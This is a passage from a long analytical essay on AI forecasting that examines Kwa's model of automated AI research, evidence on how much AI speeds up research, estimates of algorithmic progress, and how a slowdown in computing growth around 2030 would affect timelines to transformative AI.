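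| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 | Doubling both labour and compute raises research output 1.7 to 2 times |
| α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 | How much labour matters relative to compute |
| β | 0.3 to 1 | After each tenfold gain in efficiency, the same effort brings growth 2 to 10 times slower |
| L | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year | Hiring |
| C | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly | Computing power |

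Kwa calls these values "basically educated guesses" from other models and from asking around, and he spent about 15 hours on the whole project. The simulation draws the uncertain inputs from triangular distributions, so values near the ends of a range are rare.

A short calculation gives a date close to Kwa's median. If AI could do 37.5% of research in January 2026 and 1/v is 2.85, the middle of its range, reaching 99% takes about two million times as much effective compute. Effective compute initially grows 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), and at that pace the increase takes 5.7 years, until the autumn of 2031. Kwa's median is about a year later because algorithms get harder to improve and computing power grows more slowly after 2029.

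### The speed-up rule

Kwa assumes that AI does its tasks so quickly that they never delay the others, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − f) times as much labour, as in Davidson's model. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it.

That ratio is the speed-up in labour. In the first equation, the speed-up in research is this ratio raised to the power α, which Kwa puts between about 0.1 and 0.35. The last two columns below use the middle and top of that range.

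| Share automated (f) | Labour on each remaining task, 1/(1 − f) | Research speed at α = 0.21 | Research speed at α = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.33 times | 1.06 times | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.16 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1.6 times | 2.2 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 2.6 times | 5 times |

Even 99% automation makes research less than three times as fast at the middle value, because a hundred people working in parallel on the same computers achieve far less than a hundred times as much as one. Most of the 300-fold to 3,000-fold rise in research output by 2035 in Kwa's simulations therefore comes from growth in computing power. Computing power grows about a thousandfold by then, which multiplies research output by more than a hundred, while automation multiplies it by about three.

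### How conservative is it?

Kwa describes three of his assumptions as deliberately conservative. The first is that nothing grows faster than exponentially unless computing power or hiring does. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, accelerating time horizons produce many of the earliest dates.

He also assumes that AI never automates all of AI research, however capable it becomes. His automation curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so human labour always limits the pace of research. In the AI Futures Model, the curve for coding levels off at 105%, so AI does all the coding at some finite level of compute.

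The third assumption is that extra AI labour can't substitute for scarce human labour at all, which in Davidson's model is the limit as ρ goes to minus infinity. Davidson sets ρ to −0.5, and the AI Futures Model uses about −2.

Other assumptions in the model make its predicted date earlier. Kwa multiplies labour and compute together, so unlimited compute would give unlimited progress even with a fixed staff. He argues that this matters little because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10-fold to 100-fold over the period. The model also starts with growth of fivefold a year, well above the threefold that Epoch AI found for algorithms, so it combines cautious assumptions about feedback with a high initial growth rate.

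### Will any reasonable model give a date before 2036?

In Kwa's sensitivity test, slow automation and a high β delayed the median most. Labour's share of research had little effect, because labour and computing power are both growing quickly.

Kwa reports that slow automation alone moves the median into 2036 once 1/v exceeds 3.6, and his range for 1/v goes up to 4.2. These figures don't quite support his conclusion that it takes both factors to put the median after 2036. If the distribution peaks in the middle of his range, about one run in ten has a value above 3.6. Rein, his colleague at METR, preferred a range of 2.1 to 4.2, which would raise that to about one in six.

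Kwa draws a much broader claim from these experiments. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless AI progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. He uses "a wall" to mean something like growth in computing and staff slowing around 2030, with no new architectures and nothing new that companies can usefully spend on. Many sceptics expect roughly that, so they have little reason to disagree with his claim.

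The claim also goes further than Kwa's model does. AI that does 99% of research tasks may still need people for the hardest 1%, and if those tasks are choosing what to study, it isn't a superhuman researcher. A model can also give a later date without any wall. For example, if time horizons grow exponentially and double every ten months, they reach Lifland's 125-year requirement at the end of 2040. Kwa could call those settings unreasonable, but he would need to argue for that. As a claim about medians, the claim agrees with most models that use data from 2025 or later.

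In the comments on Kwa's note, one of the AI Futures Model's developers said his model's forecast of 99% automation before 2040 was implausibly confident. Kwa replied that his overall views were definitely more uncertain than the model's forecast. Another reader added bottlenecks to the model and was surprised that they delayed the date by only about two years. The shape of the automation curve and the growth of computing power mattered much more. A third was uneasy that the model, like many others, leaves out the data that AI needs to learn from.

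Kwa defended the shape of the curve with a rough check against past progress. If AI could do at most 20% of AI research at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, the curve is already fairly steep. With effective compute growing 13-fold a year, those figures imply a 1/v of 2.9 or less, close to the middle of his range. Both percentages were guesses, however. He and the developer agreed that, by the end of 2026, measurements of how much AI speeds up research might be better evidence than time horizons.

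### Measuring the speed-up

Experiments that measure how much AI speeds up work have become harder to run as AI has improved. In February, METR (2026) reported that developers increasingly refused to do half their work without AI, even when paid $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% said they were withholding tasks from the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial was missing the people and tasks likely to gain most from AI, so METR thinks the speed-up it measured is probably a lower bound.

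Surveys, by contrast, can overstate the speed-up. In an earlier METR trial, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) estimated how much this speeds up research as a whole. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and nothing else has sped up, their research output rises by the square root of eight, or 2.8-fold. This result hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other work. He lowered his central estimate to about 2.5-fold because AI writes wordier code and people now ask for code they would never have bothered to write.

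Epoch AI, an outside group, examined the public repository for OpenAI's coding tool Codex. On a small but growing share of working days, one contributor produced changes that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. These times are also estimates, because Epoch AI got them from three AI models.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that AI was "well short" of causing a sustained doubling in the company's overall pace of progress, and that the gains were mostly in engineering, not research judgement. Kwa's estimate is consistent with this because progress also depends on computing power. He uses a rule from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress scales with labour to the power of 0.55, so researchers who get 2.8 times as much done make overall progress only 1.8 times as fast. To double the pace, they would have to get 3.5 times as much done.

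### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic also estimates the share of its research that its models carry out with people supervising only the general direction. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Anthropic put this share at 1% in March and 26% in August. If we treat it as f, that rise is about nine times as fast as the middle of Kwa's ranges implies. At that rate, automation would reach 99% by spring 2027. But this projection rests on only five months of one company's figures, on its own index. The index also leaves out work in which AI helps a person who stays closely involved, so it may be a poor measure of the total speed-up.

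OpenAI's data on its own research tasks show a similar level and a slower trend. Its agents succeeded at 35% of tasks of four to eight hours in October. If AI could take over 35% of all research tasks, then under Kwa's rule each remaining task would get 1.5 times as much labour and research would be about 10% faster. This is only a rough guide, because a success rate isn't the share of tasks automated.

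In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam argues from such figures that the feedback is weak. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his case: OpenAI's agents can automate only short pieces of research, each gain in ability adds less speed than the last, and progress had not yet accelerated when he wrote in September. The same post cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that every unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before.

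METR's November report on Anthropic weakens the last of Naam's points. METR found that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It was much less sure of its 80% figure for AI's share, which it called a guess.

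April's finding is out of date, because the reported acceleration has risen quickly. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that Anthropic's estimate in September was at least 1.5. *Iron Makes Iron* says that Anthropic told prospective investors, a few days before METR's report, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

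Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. *Iron Makes Iron* mentions sceptics who attribute Anthropic's gains to its spending on computing power, which is growing even faster. METR's finding about training compute answers only part of that objection, since companies also use computing power for experiments. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much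 AI is speeding up research.

If METR is right, the feedback in Kwa's model is probably too weak. With every input at the middle of its range, the model implies that AI now does about 55% of research tasks and makes research 1.2 times as fast. METR's estimates imply that AI makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Kwa's model would need 93% automation to produce that speed-up, or 79% with the highest α. Only the bottom of METR's range, a total acceleration of 1.3 times, is compatible with the model's central case.

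### Does the loop sustain itself?

A feedback loop can speed up research without being strong enough to keep accelerating by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with no growth in staff or computing power. This requires a 1% improvement in algorithms to raise the rate of further improvement by more than 1%, after accounting for both diminishing returns to research and the help that more capable AI gives.

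They estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reported gains suggest the figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, though it has been increasing. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call this calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

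Naam thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough. This disagreement shows how little anyone knows about where the threshold lies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a loop can pass the threshold before any acceleration is visible, and that companies that share improvements can pass it together even if none would alone.

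Kwa's median date of 2032 doesn't depend on a self-sustaining loop, since none of his runs has one. At high levels of automation, his equations give such a loop only if α × v is greater than β. With middle values, α × v is 0.07 and β is 0.65, so the loop is about nine times too weak, which is within Naam's estimate. Even the most favourable combination in Kwa's ranges gives 0.23 for α × v and 0.3 for β.

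### If the feedback stays weak

We can also remove the feedback altogether. The dates below come from a rough reconstruction of Kwa's model with the other inputs at the middle of their ranges. In the last column, AI keeps getting better at research tasks, but research goes no faster than it would if AI's share had stayed at its January 2026 level.

| Inputs | 99% automation with Kwa's feedback | Without further feedback |
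|---|---|---|
| All in the middle of their ranges | Early 2033 | Late 2033 |
| Strongly diminishing returns (β = 1) | Mid-2035 | Early 2036 |
| Slow automation (1/v = 4.2) | **Early 2038** | **Late 2038** |
| Both | **Early 2042** | **Late 2042** |

Removing the feedback delays every date by less than a year and changes the probability for 2036 very little. If β and 1/v vary across Kwa's ranges, about 95% of combinations reach 99% automation by the end of 2036 with feedback, and about 90% without it. These percentages are too high to take literally because they leave out any doubt about the equations.

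Weak feedback is therefore a good reason to doubt forecasts of automated research in 2027, but it gives little reason to expect automation only after 2036. Kwa's model produces a date that late only if algorithms improve or computing power grows more slowly than he assumes, or if the last tasks are much harder to automate than the first.

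## How fast algorithms improve, and how much the forecasts depend on it

Kwa's model starts with algorithms improving fivefold a year, whereas in Davidson's default run they improve about 1.3-fold a year. Over ten years, Kwa's starting rate would multiply effective compute by about ten million, and Davidson's rate would multiply it by 14. Published estimates range even more widely, from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, mostly because researchers have measured different things.

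### Estimating the rate

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a score and track how much computation it takes to reach it over time. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown found that matching AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

Most later estimates come from fitting a formula to many models at once, with performance depending on both computation and date. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They adapted the Chinchilla law so that loss also falls with time:

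L = A·N^(−α)·e^(−at) + B·D^(−β)·e^(−bt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b set how quickly methods improve. The formula omits the irreducible loss, which couldn't be estimated reliably from the data. A year of better methods shrinks the first term as much as multiplying the number of parameters, N, by e^(a/α) would, and the second as much as multiplying the training text, D, by e^(b/β) would. Computation is proportional to N × D, so the yearly gain in efficiency is the product of these two factors. The computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain per year that is usually rounded to three.

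Erdil and Besiroglu had already applied this approach to image recognition in 2022 and found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved every nine months, an improvement of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributes about 45% of the progress in that field to better algorithms, another 45% to more computation and the rest to more data.

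Language models soon get nearly full marks on any one test, which makes long trends hard to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 tests into a single capability scale and fitted

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b represents the quality of the methods. To find k, they used families of Meta's Llama models, since each family has one training recipe and several sizes. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain was e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold. Capability as a whole rose by 0.55 a year, which means that better methods supplied slightly more than half of the progress.

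The estimate of progress depends heavily on which model family k comes from. It is fourfold with Llama 2 and 20-fold with Llama 3.1. The team distrusted the higher figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did a similar calculation using METR's time horizons instead of test scores and got a figure of 3.5-fold. Their measure is closer to useful work, and it captures some of the gains from post-training, the training that follows text prediction. But they too relied on just two model families to estimate the effect of extra computation.

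| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.8 to 6 (80%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scores on 38 tests | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizons | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 (95%) |

These intervals are probably still too narrow. After a data update, the interval for the 2024 estimate widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold. The 2024 formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any date. Parker Whitfill has pointed out that if the companies with the most computing power also have the best methods, the formula attributes some of the methods' gains to computing power. The estimate is then too low, and it is too high if smaller developers have the best methods. In Epoch AI's *The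 least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led both Epoch studies, calls this problem potentially devastating and accepts that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of his 2024 figure.

A threefold gain has some independent support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the 2024 estimate with Anthropic head Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold and with an estimate of about threefold, which is based on how much the price of running open models has fallen after allowing for cheaper hardware.

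### Catching up is faster than advancing the frontier

The highest estimate comes from Scher (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* examines how quickly later developers reduce the computation needed to match an existing result. For each of several score levels on a composite index, Scher fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with less computation than any before them. The median slope was a 16-fold reduction a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold.

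The slopes ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold, and some of the lines joined only two or three models. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that the result depended largely on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Scher removed them and still got a median of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold. Shah withdrew that objection but still considers the estimate too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to the tests, and partly because reasoning models shift some of the computation from training to running. Even so, he forecast that the computation needed to match one recent Chinese model would fall about 13-fold over the following year, which Scher also thought likely.

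Catching up is easier than extending the frontier because a later developer knows the result is possible and can often learn from the model that achieved it. In distillation, a small model trains on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT using 3% of the training computation, but it needed an already trained BERT to learn from. A forecast of transformative AI needs the rate at which better methods extend the frontier, so using the 16-fold or 60-fold figure would give dates much too early.

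### Data and post-training

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that the term misleads because it covers all improvement that growth in computation doesn't explain. Developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training small models with each year's public recipe on each year's public collection of text, from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data cut the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes over the same period cut it 3.7-fold. The newest recipe and data together cut it about 15-fold (1.57-fold a year), much less than the 44-fold product of the separate gains.

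Patel and Han list several reasons why this is lower than the usual threefold. Their models were too small to benefit from some innovations, and their tests were fairly easy multiple-choice questions. They also didn't study synthetic data or text written by experts. On the other hand, careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to also learn from mediocre text.

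Including post-training would raise the estimates. Early reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models trained with about ten times the computation, though they cost more to run. Companies publish too little about how much computation post-training uses for anyone to fit a trend. Ho guesses that algorithms improve about tenfold a year when all training is counted, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold, but he admits that his guess might change from day to day.

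### Gains that appear only at large scale

If algorithms had become ten times as efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3 would have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. The two designs don't look different enough to explain such a large gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to look for the unexplained gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

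An initial set of experiments removed one innovation at a time, a method called ablation, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations saved less than half the computation. Together, all the tested changes since the LSTM, the standard language network before 2017, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7 times. By comparison, the 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

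Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers, the design that replaced them, at a range of sizes. Transformers needed 7.9 times less computation than LSTMs to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one, so their advantage grew with scale. Undoing the main changes made to transformers since 2017 hardly altered how they scaled, so the growing advantage came from the transformer itself.

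Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, these results give a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year.

| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Multiplier at 2023 scale | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and text (the Chinchilla law) | 3.7 | Yes |
| Everything else included | 2.6 | No |

On this account, most of the efficiency gained over those years came from applying two innovations at ever larger scale. The rest contributed about 9% a year. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. A modern transformer with one further improvement, trained on ever more computation, seems to gain 63% a year in efficiency compared with an LSTM, but nothing compared with an ordinary transformer.

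This is the best explanation so far for the gap between the statistical estimates and the experiments, but it rests on experiments with very small models. The largest had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the scale of 2023. The experiments also didn't vary the data. Scale can't explain everything, because Epoch AI finds that AI kept improving over a recent year in which training computation grew little. Nor can the data from 2012 to 2023 show whether this explanation is right, because Ho and colleagues found that formulas in which the benefit of scale changes over time fitted about as well as the one they chose.

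### What the forecasting models assume

| Model | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's Direct Approach | About 2-fold, up to a ceiling | Image recognition, reduced by a third |
| The same, with superforecasters' inputs | 1.2-fold to 1.6-fold | Forecasts about image classifiers |
| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | About 1.3-fold before AI helps | Growth in research effort |
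| John's rerun of it | 3-fold (1.5-fold in his conservative scenario) | Language models |
| GATE | 1.7-fold to 2.5-fold | Language and vision |
| Kwa's model | 5-fold in January 2026 | Judgement |
| AI Futures Model | No fixed rate | Follows from staff, computing power and research skill |
| METR's task-horizon trend | None stated | Included in the doubling time |

All the stated rates except Kwa's are threefold or less, so most of these models assume slower progress than Ho's current guess of tenfold, though not slower than in the small-scale experiments.

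To see how much the rate matters, suppose that the physical computation in the largest training run grows fourfold a year from the end of 2026, or 0.60 orders of magnitude. If algorithms improve g-fold a year, then

years to arrival = gap / (0.60 + log₁₀ g)

where the gap is the number of orders of magnitude between effective compute at the end of 2026 and the training requirement. Dates in bold fall after 2036.

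| Gap (orders of magnitude) | 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 6-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2033 | 2031 | 2030 | 2030 |
| 8 | **2037** | 2034 | 2032 | 2031 |
| 10 | **2039** | 2036 | 2034 | 2033 |
| Largest gap closed by the end of 2036 | 7.8 | 10.8 | 13.8 | 16.0 |

If algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year, the slowest rate considered, a gap of eight or more orders of magnitude would not close by the end of 2036. Smaller gaps would close by then, as would all the gaps at the faster rates. Fourfold annual growth in computation would close a gap of six orders of magnitude in that time even if algorithms stopped improving. Slowing algorithmic improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold a year changes the forecast much more than raising it to tenfold, because at high rates the gap closes well before 2036 anyway.

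The gaps in the table are wide by the models' standards. If effective compute has grown 12-fold a year since 2024, as John assumed, the level at the end of 2026 is about three orders of magnitude below his requirement and about seven below Davidson's original 10³⁶ FLOP. Slower algorithmic progress would widen some of these gaps and make them take longer to close. If algorithmic efficiency has grown 1.5-fold a year since 2023 instead of threefold, effective compute in 2026 is almost an order of magnitude lower, and a requirement stated in 2023 terms is that much further away.

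The fourfold growth is an assumption that isolates the effect of algorithms. Sustaining it for ten years would take a millionfold increase in computation.

### If computing power for experiments stops growing

Algorithmic progress may depend on computation, although the table treats the two as separate. A new method may show its advantage only in a large training run, as the transformer seems to have done. Researchers may also need large experiments to discover which methods work.

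Whitfill and colleagues account for the need for experiments by assuming in their model that computing power, instead of researchers' labour, drives algorithmic progress. As in Kwa's model, ideas get harder to find, so progress slows if that computing power stops growing.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency is tripling each year when computing power and staff both stop growing. Kwa puts β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, between 0.3 and 1. Over the next ten years, efficiency would then rise only 130-fold if β is 0.3, or 12-fold if β is 1, instead of the 59,000-fold that continued tripling would give.

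More researchers could make up for some of this. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human labour to the model, using estimates for OpenAI in which labour has about two-thirds of the weight in research and staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Those figures imply that algorithms would still improve about 1.35-fold a year if computing power for experiments stayed constant. Kwa gives labour only about a quarter of the weight, which would reduce the improvement to 1.1-fold a year. If AI could do the researchers' work, the supply of labour might grow far faster than 1.6-fold a year, so how much automated research could achieve without more chips depends on the weight given to labour.

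It is hard to tell from the historical record what that weight should be, because computing power, staff and the quality of methods all grew together. People who build the largest models tend to stress computing power. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many ideas that look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Conversely, training a model the size of GPT-2 to reason would probably have achieved little, so developers who tested the method only at that size might have dismissed it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on computing could therefore prevent researchers from discovering better algorithms, as well as from benefiting from them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that, if so, the apparent past gains from algorithms would have been much smaller without growing computation.

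The best evidence on the other side is about data. Patel and Han measured their 1.57-fold yearly gain without making the training runs any larger, so some progress clearly doesn't require larger runs. Researchers can also test many data improvements in small experiments. Ryan Greenblatt has observed that automated researchers could do this kind of work, so progress on data might speed up once AI does more of the research. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examined whether data shortages would stop such an acceleration and concluded that they would only slow it down.

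But the people who assembled those newer datasets had more computing power each year, so even the 1.57-fold figure doesn't measure progress with a fixed supply of computing power. Most of the datasets Patel and Han tested were also selected from the same archive of web pages, and better selection from a fixed archive can't keep improving the data forever. Ho leans towards thinking that computing power is a strong bottleneck, because researchers would already have found large gains that didn't need scale if they were easy to find. He doesn't think this rules out a rapid acceleration, and gives about a 15% chance to something like five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year.

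Algorithms would probably keep improving if experiments got no more computing power, but at well under the threefold a year that John's rerun assumes. A rate between 1.1-fold and 1.6-fold a year would fit most of this evidence, unless AI labour turns out to be a good substitute for experiments.

### Whether slow algorithms alone are enough

Slow algorithmic progress would probably not push the probability of transformative AI by 2036 below 10% in Epoch AI's model. In a simplified version of the current Direct Approach, the probability falls from about 70% to roughly one half if algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year from 2023. With no algorithmic progress after 2023, it is still about a third, because spending and hardware keep growing in the model and its range for the training requirement includes many values not far above existing training runs. Both reduced estimates could be off by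 about ten percentage points.

Davidson's model already assumes slow algorithmic progress, and it still gives a 32% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Using his lowest value for the returns to software research delays its arrival by a year, which would reduce that chance to just under 30%.

Kwa's model is more sensitive to the rate of algorithmic improvement, because his range for the remaining distance to 99% automation is narrower. Starting the simulation at 1.5-fold instead of fivefold has a modest effect, because rapid growth in staff and computing power soon speeds up algorithmic progress again. In a rough reconstruction with his other inputs at their middle values, the lower starting rate delays 99% automation from early 2033 to about the end of 2034. Keeping the rate at 1.5-fold until 2036 has a much larger effect, and about a quarter of runs reach 99% automation by then. The share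 falls to ten percent if the rate stays at about 1.25-fold.

A rate that low has some published support, but all of it is limited. The rate is near the bottom of the superforecasters' range, though they were answering a question about image classifiers. It matches what Patel and Han found for model recipes without better data, but better data counts towards efficiency however developers obtain it. Whitfill's worst case for bias in the 2024 estimate would be lower still, but Whitfill's own later estimate is 3.5-fold. Algorithmic progress would also have to slow this much while computing power and staff kept growing fast, which is hard to reconcile with either side of the argument about experiments. Slower algorithmic progress alone is therefore very unlikely to bring the probability of transformative AI by 2036 below ten percent. A slowdown in the growth of computing power is more likely to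 do so, because it could slow algorithmic progress as well.

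## What a slowdown in computing growth around 2030 would do

Most of the four- to fivefold yearly growth in training computation has come from larger budgets, which can't triple every year for long. When budgets grow more slowly, algorithms may improve more slowly too, since researchers also need computing power to test new methods. The effect on AI in 2036 depends on how much progress it makes before the slowdown begins.

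### Power, chips and money

If power use keeps growing at its current rate, the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Meta's planned Hyperion data centre, which Epoch AI expects in late 2029 or 2030, will have a little over 1.5 gigawatts. Connecting a site to the grid can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. Developers of several American projects therefore plan to generate their own electricity.

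Chip production looked less restrictive when the safety report came out in February. The report estimates that by 2030 chip production could support a training run 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's, ten times what the trend requires, provided investment continues. But memory chips have since run short. Samsung and SK hynix couldn't make as many as the big cloud companies wanted in 2026, and a Moody's analyst quoted in The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix to maintain strong earnings* (2026) thinks the cloud companies would otherwise have invested more. Buyers have already reserved almost all AI memory for 2027 and 2028.

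Capital spending was still growing quickly at the end of 2026. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research firm TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies to have doubled their capital spending to $957 billion in 2026, and to exceed $1.5 trillion in 2027. But capital spending now exceeds what the biggest spenders earn from their operations, so they have begun to borrow heavily. In a November survey cited in PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of these companies to announce a spending cut within six months.

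Some banks expect growth in AI spending to end soon. UBS forecasts AI capital spending of $1 trillion in 2026, $1.4 trillion in 2027 and only $1.5 trillion in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*. JPMorgan also expects spending to level off after 2027, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026) reports. If spending follows UBS's forecast and stays flat after 2028, and chips improve 35% a year, then by a rough calculation the world's stock of AI computing power would grow about 2.2-fold in 2027, 1.8-fold in 2028 and 1.5-fold in 2030. It could grow even more slowly, because some of the extra money is paying for more expensive memory instead of more chips.

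A single company's computing power can grow faster than the world's for a time if the company takes a larger share of the total. The safety report cites an estimate that one company may own between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips. Taking a larger share can postpone a slowdown in the largest training runs by a few years at most.

### Lead times

Larger projects also take longer to plan and build. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how that lead time grows with a company's investment in computing power.

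| What the company has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Near zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

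Lead times grow by about a year with each tenfold increase in investment. Epoch AI expects investors to expand in stages, waiting to see what one stage earns before paying for the next, so longer projects mean slower growth. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025, and that stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would be worth a trillion dollars by about 2030, but Epoch AI estimates about 2035 when lead times are included.

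A five-year delay looks too long. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so adding a year for each would give 2032 or 2033. Epoch AI gets the later date by letting the delays accumulate, and it accepts that each increase might add as little as four months. Companies can also build quickly, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and a developer can apply for permits before it has the money.

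Investors have so far been less cautious than Epoch AI expected. Companies had committed much of their 2027 spending by the end of 2026, and a Moody's analyst said the companies considered investing too little a greater risk than investing too much. Physical delays are harder to avoid. A chip factory that a company starts planning in 2032 would add almost no computing power before the end of 2036.

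### Why horizons might slow in step

Whitfill and colleagues worked out in November 2025 what slower computing growth would do to METR's task-horizon trend. They assume that an agent's time horizon, H, depends only on effective compute, which is training compute, C, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A. Then

growth of H = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

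Their equation for algorithms resembles GATE's, except that the only input is E, the computing power used for experiments:

rate of increase of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. If algorithms improve too fast, the difficulty rises faster than the experiments grow, and progress slows. If they improve too slowly, the reverse happens. Progress therefore settles at

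growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If a company always divides its research computing between training and experiments in the same proportion, C and E grow at the same rate, and

growth of H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research computing

Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons grew at a steady rate, and OpenAI's research computing grew at a roughly steady rate. This means that γ, the ratio of horizon growth to computing growth, stayed roughly constant. If it remains constant, halving the growth rate of computing would also halve the growth rate of time horizons, and their doubling time would rise from seven months to 14.

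The team tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Across 30 data points, a single slope for both families explained 90.6% of the variation within each combination of family and test. The horizons levelled off slightly for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text. Correcting for this with the Chinchilla law raised the share explained to 94.9%.

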